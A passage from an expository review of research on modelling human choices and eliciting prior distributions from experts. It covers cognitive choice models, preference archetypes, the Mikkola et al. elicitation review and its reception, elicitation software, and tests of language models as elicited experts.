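A new option adds a positive term to the denominator, which lowers the probability of every existing option. Whatever the utility function, adding a worse version of London cannot make London more popular. Yet psychologists have repeatedly observed such effects, and some have concluded that people have no stable preferences.

De Peuter and colleagues build on a different explanation, which their co-author Andrew Howes developed with others. In this model, a person has stable preferences but only a noisy impression of each option's utility and of which option is better on each attribute. She combines these impressions and picks the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good option, so being swayed by the extra option is a sensible response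 to uncertainty.

Exact inference with this model is too slow, because the program would have to consider everything the person might have perceived. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to estimate the expected utilities and another to predict the resulting choices. They also made a combined version that draws on the linear context logit, an existing method that learns from data how the available options change the weight of each attribute. The table shows how well four models predicted real people's choices that the researchers had held out from training. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to what people chose, so lower is better.

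| Choices between | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model was significantly better than the existing methods on three of the four data sets. On the car data, the linear context logit did best, and De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train their networks well. The improvements over Bradley–Terry were modest, at most about 6 percent of the penalty.

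The inferred utilities differed much more. In the voting district data, people had chosen which of two districts looked more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. The researchers scored how well these rankings agreed with the ones implied by each model's inferred utilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29, the combined model 0.53 and the cognitive model 0.62.

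The cognitive model predicted the paired choices slightly worse than the linear context logit but recovered a utility function that matched the rankings far better. A good fit to choices therefore does not guarantee that a program has found what people value. However, the comparison rests on only six sets, and the result depended on restricting the parameters of the choice models. The researchers restricted those of the cognitive model with a prior based on their own understanding of it. Their check also compares people's judgements with other human judgements, rather than with a computed energy or a laboratory test.

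De Peuter and colleagues suggest applying their model to fine-tuning language models. They write that it could already handle responses described by a set of features, but that this would ignore the work of reading and interpreting the responses. They think extending the model to cover those steps is a promising next project.

### Faster questions and mixed preferences

Preferential Bayesian optimization has to redo a heavy calculation after each answer, while the person waits. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moved most of this work to an earlier stage by training a neural network on many artificial problems, so that it could pick the next pair of options directly. Kaski was the third of the four authors. In tests on artificial functions, the network was on average 12 times as fast as the fastest conventional method. On data about people's tastes in candy and sushi, it ranked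 second and third for finding the best option, but every method's results varied widely between runs.

Zhang and colleagues aim to find the best option efficiently. They distinguish this from tuning language models on preferences, which aims to steer the text a model produces. They note that their method does not yet account for the fact that a human makes the comparisons, and suggest adding a user model.

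The other limit is the assumption that one utility function explains all of a person's choices. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026, with Kaski as last author) allows several "archetypes", each with its own trade-off between objectives. A person might put cost first in one situation and safety in another. Some of the program's questions help identify which archetype is behind the choices, and others refine the trade-offs within it.

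The researchers tested the method on problems that included 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics process, using artificial decision makers whose priorities were economic, environmental or health-related. It found better designs than methods that assume a single utility. But the simulated choices favoured the method because they came from archetypes of the kind it assumes. When the researchers simulated only one archetype, a single-utility method did best. They say testing with human decision makers is an important next step.

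Dubey and colleagues say that the archetypes can represent one person in different situations or a group of different people. In both cases the program searches for the design with the highest average utility, weighting each archetype by how often it occurs. This may be a reasonable compromise for one person, but in a group it gives economic priorities (40 percent in the plastics example) more weight than health priorities (25 percent). Collecting more comparisons would not settle whether that is fair.

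## The review of prior elicitation: claims, reception and later work

Mikkola and colleagues posted their review as a preprint in December 2021. Statisticians had by then worked on prior elicitation for more than fifty years, but only a tiny fraction of the people who build Bayesian models used elicitation tools. The twelve authors set out to explain why and to propose remedies. The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a revised version online in May 2023 and in its December 2024 issue. The first page lists the last three authors, Kaski, Paul-Christian Bürkner and Arto Klami, as equal contributors.

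### Why so few analysts use elicitation

The review's main claim is that elicitation tools good enough to change how people build statistical models are still fairly far off. By its own account, it cannot yet offer very concrete solutions to readers who need a method for their own problem. For now, analysts often choose priors informally, from experience and published recommendations.

Mikkola and colleagues give three reasons, which they consider about equally important. The technical reason is that nobody knows how to design an accurate and fast method that works for any model. The practical reason is that elicitation tools are not integrated with the software analysts already use. Someone who builds a model in Stan, a popular language for Bayesian modelling, cannot simply launch an interface that elicits priors for it. Testing such tools is also expensive, because a realistic test would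 have to follow skilled people through weeks or months of modelling. The societal reason is that there are no well-known success stories to attract researchers and money.

They concede that the argument is circular, because a convincing success needs good tools, good tools need funding, and funders want to see a success first. They suggest starting with a single modelling system that people already use for important problems. Their example is the Stan models that researchers used to estimate how interventions affected the spread of COVID-19, where they think showing the value of elicitation would probably have been enough to get attention.

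The review also admits that some of these claims lack direct scientific evidence. Its authors knew of no systematic study of why analysts avoid elicitation, so they relied on the literature and their contact with users of Stan and similar software. That experience is relevant, but some of them develop modelling software and may be inclined to see missing software as the obstacle. A survey of analysts who considered elicitation and decided against it would be a better test.

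### The seven dimensions

Mikkola and colleagues organise a scattered literature by describing every elicitation method by seven properties, which they call the dimensions of a "hypercube". The table gives an example of each property and shows where Daee and colleagues' 2017 sparse regression method fits.

| Dimension | What can vary | The 2017 regression method |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | One unknown quantity or many; a standard curve such as the normal, or a free-form one such as a histogram | Hundreds of coefficients with a spike-and-slab prior |
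| Model | The method may suit only one kind of model, or any | Sparse linear regression only |
| Elicitation space | The expert may judge a parameter, such as a recovery rate, or an observable outcome, such as how many of ten patients recover | Parameters: the value or relevance of a coefficient |
| Elicitation model | The analyst may fit a curve to the answers, or treat them as noisy data | Noisy data |
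| Computation | Fitting a curve to three quantiles is quick; simulating outcomes after every answer can be slow | Approximations that keep the wait short |
| Interaction | The expert may answer a fixed set of questions, or each answer may determine the next question; a group may discuss until it agrees | One expert and one question at a time |
| The expert's capability | An expert without statistical training may pick realistic samples instead of stating probabilities | She need only say whether a feature is relevant |

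Mikkola and colleagues found relatively few methods that work for any model. They also found more research on eliciting one quantity at a time than on eliciting several together, although most models have more than one parameter.

### Treating the expert's answers as evidence about her beliefs

The review also proposes a general approach, which extends the idea behind the group's feedback models. The analyst first specifies p(z|q,θ), the probability that the expert gives answer z to question q if she thinks that θ is the true value. He can do this for questions about parameters and for questions about observable outcomes. If D_Θ stands for her answers about parameters and D_Y for her answers about outcomes, Bayes' rule combines them:

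p(θ|D_Y,D_Θ) ∝ p(D_Y|θ) p(D_Θ|θ) p(θ)

Here p(θ) represents what the analyst assumed about the expert's knowledge before asking her anything. The formula also assumes that, for a given θ, her errors on one type of question are unrelated to her errors on the other.

In an example with invented numbers, a doctor believes either that a drug helps 30 percent of patients or that it helps 60 percent, and the analyst initially considers the two beliefs equally likely. He asks whether the drug helps most patients and assumes that she answers in line with her belief 80 percent of the time. She says yes, so the probability that her figure is 60 percent rises to 0.8. He then asks how many patients out of ten would typically improve, and assumes that her answer varies as much as the result in ten real patients would. She says five. This answer is almost twice as likely if her figure is 60 percent than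 if it is 30, so the probability rises to 0.89.

As in the regression studies, the same model can choose the questions. Averaging over the analyst's current beliefs about θ gives the probability of each possible answer to question q:

p(z|q) = ∫ p(z|q,θ) p(θ) dθ

The facilitator then asks the question with the largest expected gain in information. Software could take over this role as an "AI-assistant". The simplest version would consist of a user model and a rule for choosing questions. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that a more capable one could also allow for the expert's biases and for questions she cannot answer usefully.

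The review includes the 2017 regression method as a worked example, but says that showing data to the expert during elicitation, as several related studies did, is unconventional. According to the review, there was also no known proof that any active elicitation method converges as the number of questions grows.

A weakness of the proposal is that it describes the expert as having one value of θ in mind. A prior is supposed to express the expert's uncertainty, but with enough consistent answers the analyst's distribution would shrink towards that value even if the expert was quite unsure of it. A 2020 method by Marcelo Hartmann and colleagues, also among the review's examples, avoids this problem. The expert gives probabilities for ranges of outcomes, and the program estimates the settings of her whole prior distribution instead of a single θ.

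### Criteria and calls to action

Mikkola and colleagues take four criteria for a good elicitation method from earlier work by Sindhu Johnson and colleagues:

- validity: whether the prior captures what the expert believes;
- reliability: whether repeating the elicitation gives the same prior;
- responsiveness: whether the prior changes when her beliefs change;
- feasibility: how much time and money the elicitation takes.

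Validity may be the hardest to measure. Asking the expert whether the prior looks right is not conclusive, because the biases that distorted her answers may also distort her judgment of the prior. The time she takes is an uncertain measure of feasibility, since she may finish quickly because she is tired and careless. The authors suggest training participants on data from a known model with known priors and checking whether a method recovers those priors. They cite only three projects that compared several elicitation methods with real people, all in specific applications.

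The group's regression studies mainly measured prediction error, which is not one of the four criteria. Mikkola and colleagues recommend considering prediction error too, because a biased prior may have a negligible effect on the final result. An analyst often needs only the right order of magnitude, or a prior that rules out nonsensical outcomes.

The review ends with four calls to action. The first is for methods that suit practical modelling. These should work with any model, use the expert's time efficiently and make it easier to elicit priors on many parameters together. The second is for open, modular software that connects to existing modelling tools. The third is for ways to evaluate methods with few resources, ideally through a shared testbed. The fourth is for "spearhead examples" that show the value of elicitation on problems society cares about.

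### Reception

Dmytro Perepolkin, who also develops elicitation methods, posted a long review of the preprint on PREreview, a public review site, on 9 December 2021. Perepolkin (2021) called the paper a "great and needed review" but thought it combined two papers, a survey and a proposal for a new framework, and wanted the proposal moved to the front. The published version largely fixes this. It puts the detailed survey in a supplement and has 33 pages, compared with the preprint's 60.

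Another objection concerned the word "overfitting". Mikkola and colleagues use it to mean asking more questions than are needed to determine a curve, which they consider desirable because the extra answers allow for imprecision. Perepolkin replied that a curve that misses some answers is underfitting, and that the analyst should help the expert correct inconsistencies instead of fitting a curve to them. Mikkola and colleagues kept the term. Perepolkin is right that it is confusing, especially as Kaski's group also uses "overfitting" for counting the training data twice. Asking extra questions is still sensible, because without them the analyst might not discover that the answers are inconsistent.

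Perepolkin also worried that p(θ), the analyst's own starting assumption, could influence what the analyst presents as the expert's prior, especially if the expert answers only a few questions. According to the published version, the analyst can choose an "objective" prior, one set by a formal rule instead of anyone's opinion. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the sparse regression example, the analyst assumed that 30 percent of features matter. When an expert who is right 70 percent of the time answered "relevant", the resulting probability that the feature matters was 0.50. If the analyst had assumed 10 percent, the same answer would have given 0.21. The analyst can legitimately use such a result for prediction, because the starting assumption is part of the model, but could not present either number as the expert's opinion.

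Perepolkin raised the most far-reaching objection, which was economic. He suggested that few people use elicitation because it brings a low return on effort, and that collecting more data is usually easier, even when data are scarce. He proposed comparing the value of a refined prior with the value of additional data for each decision. Mikkola and colleagues also ask whether domain knowledge is worth the effort, but they answer with a rule of thumb from earlier literature that elicitation is worthwhile when there is substantial prior knowledge and little data. Daee and colleagues' comparison of expert answers with extra reviews is a step towards what Perepolkin wanted, though it counted samples rather than costs. His argument is convincing where data are easy to collect, but much weaker for a rare cancer.

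Aki Vehtari, a co-author of the review, announced the preprint on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One commenter, whom a later commenter identifies as Gelman, praised the paper and extended its argument from priors to whole models. He complained that people "strain on the gnat of the prior distribution" while accepting the likelihood, a much larger assumption, without question.

Another commenter remembered Joseph Kadane describing, around 1982, how hard it was to elicit covariance matrices. People gave combinations of numbers that no real quantities could have, for instance that A rises with B and B with C, but A falls steeply as C rises. The commenter concluded that analysts should estimate covariances from data rather than elicit them. Mikkola and colleagues agree that people judge correlations badly. One remedy they suggest is a hierarchical prior, in which many parameters share a few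 settings. For a model with an average for each of 50 hospitals, the expert would then give four numbers instead of 50 separate priors.

In the review, Mikkola and colleagues advise against asking an expert for a full probability density, the height of the curve at every value, because even simpler probability judgements are hard. Pitcan (2026) disputes this advice in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*. Pitcan has the expert give example values and say how plausible each one is, then fits a curve to those judgements. For the two families of curves considered, Pitcan calculates that the judgements improve on using the examples alone as long as their typical error stays below roughly 60 percent. The review's warning suggests less room for error, but Pitcan's calculation assumes that errors are random, which would not be true of an expert who consistently makes her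 curve too narrow.

### Software since the review

Progress has been clearest on software. Icazatti, Abril-Pla and colleagues (2023) released *PreliZ*, an open-source Python toolbox for prior elicitation. Three of its four authors, not including Kaski, had also worked on the review. Its documentation, *Exploring and eliciting probability distributions*, describes tools for questions about single parameters and about observable outcomes. The developers aim for compatibility with modelling languages such as PyMC and PyStan, the connection the review found missing. They also follow the review's advice to avoid full automation and "keep the human in the loop".

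Bürkner's group has worked on the harder problem of supporting many kinds of model. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a Python package that turns answers about almost any quantity into a prior. Suppose that an expert states the quartiles she expects for an outcome. The program starts with a trial prior, draws parameter values from it, simulates outcomes and computes their quartiles. It then adjusts the prior's settings, λ, to reduce the total mismatch

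L(λ) = Σ_m w_m D_m(t_m(λ), t̂_m),

where t̂_m is one of the expert's answers, t_m(λ) the corresponding simulated value, D_m a measure of the gap between them and w_m the weight of that answer. The program repeats these steps until the mismatch stops shrinking.

Quite different priors can match the same answers from an expert. Bockting and Bürkner therefore recommend running the program from different starting points and showing the resulting priors to the expert. If she finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask her more questions. Questions about outcomes are easier to answer than questions about parameters, but they are particularly likely to leave this ambiguity.

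*elicito* largely meets the first two calls, since it is modular, works with many models and can learn a joint prior over several parameters. But it fits a prior to the expert's answers without using the review's model of how an expert responds. The analyst also decides what to ask before the expert answers, so the workflow does not include the active questioning that Kaski's group developed. Its single framework should make different methods easier to compare, which would help with the third call.

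### Language models as experts

The review proposes an AI system that asks the questions, and since 2024 researchers have also tried using AI to answer them. In *AutoElicit* (2024), Capstick and colleagues asked a language model to play a domain expert and combined its answers to many rephrasings of the same request into a prior. This often reduced prediction error when there were few labelled examples. Human experts can also give advice in ordinary language, without stating any probabilities, and the model uses it to revise the prior.

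The language models seem better at identifying the direction of an effect than at setting the uncertainty in their priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that they identified the correct direction for different associations, but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident. The direction is still useful, since it was the most helpful information the two myeloma specialists provided.

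*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated population statistics and gave 95 percent intervals. The intervals contained the true value far less than 95 percent of the time. Hobor and colleagues reported in 2026 that the rate ranged from 9 to 44 percent across eleven models. Conformal prediction can correct this by adjusting the intervals until they reach the intended rate. Giving the models web search had mixed results and made some of the accurate ones worse.

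In November 2026, Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* reported the kind of comparative test that the review called for, although with language models as the experts. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a prior mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, then compared the resulting priors with conventional ones centred on zero. The table gives the root mean squared error after training on 20 samples.

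| Data | Best conventional prior | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| New York housing, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The New York result, a 5.8 percent improvement, is the most convincing because the data are newer than the model's training data, so the model cannot have memorised them. A few extreme test cases caused the poor result on the real California data. Without them, the language model's prior had an error of 0.686, compared with 0.722 for the conventional prior that had done best overall. On 18 further problems, the language model's estimates helped on six and hurt on four. Stronger models than these two were already available when the paper appeared, so newer ones may do better.

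When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, Claude gave every coefficient a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, a standard uninformative choice. Its useful knowledge therefore came from what the names meant. Much of the error arose because the models described each feature's effect on its own, while a regression coefficient describes its effect with the other features held fixed. For example, larger houses cost more, but the coefficient for the number of rooms may be negative if the regression also includes floor area.

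An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and the two companies' models. An analyst who treated the 20 answers as independent opinions would become much too confident, as if they had counted the training data twice. This is a problem for any method that relies on rephrasing a prompt to get more information.

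Zou and Liu had more success when they ignored the models' stated uncertainty and used the data to determine how far to trust the estimates. This cut the harm from a wrong estimate, measured against a standard weak prior, to about a quarter. Daee and colleagues' five-part scheme allows something similar for human experts.

There has been less progress on the call for spearhead examples. Bockting and Bürkner demonstrate *elicito* on a simple case study. *AutoElicit* comes closer because it greatly improved predictions of urinary tract infections on a private data set. This is a medically important problem with few labelled cases, but the knowledge came from a language model, so the result is stronger evidence that informative priors help than that interviewing human experts is worth the effort.
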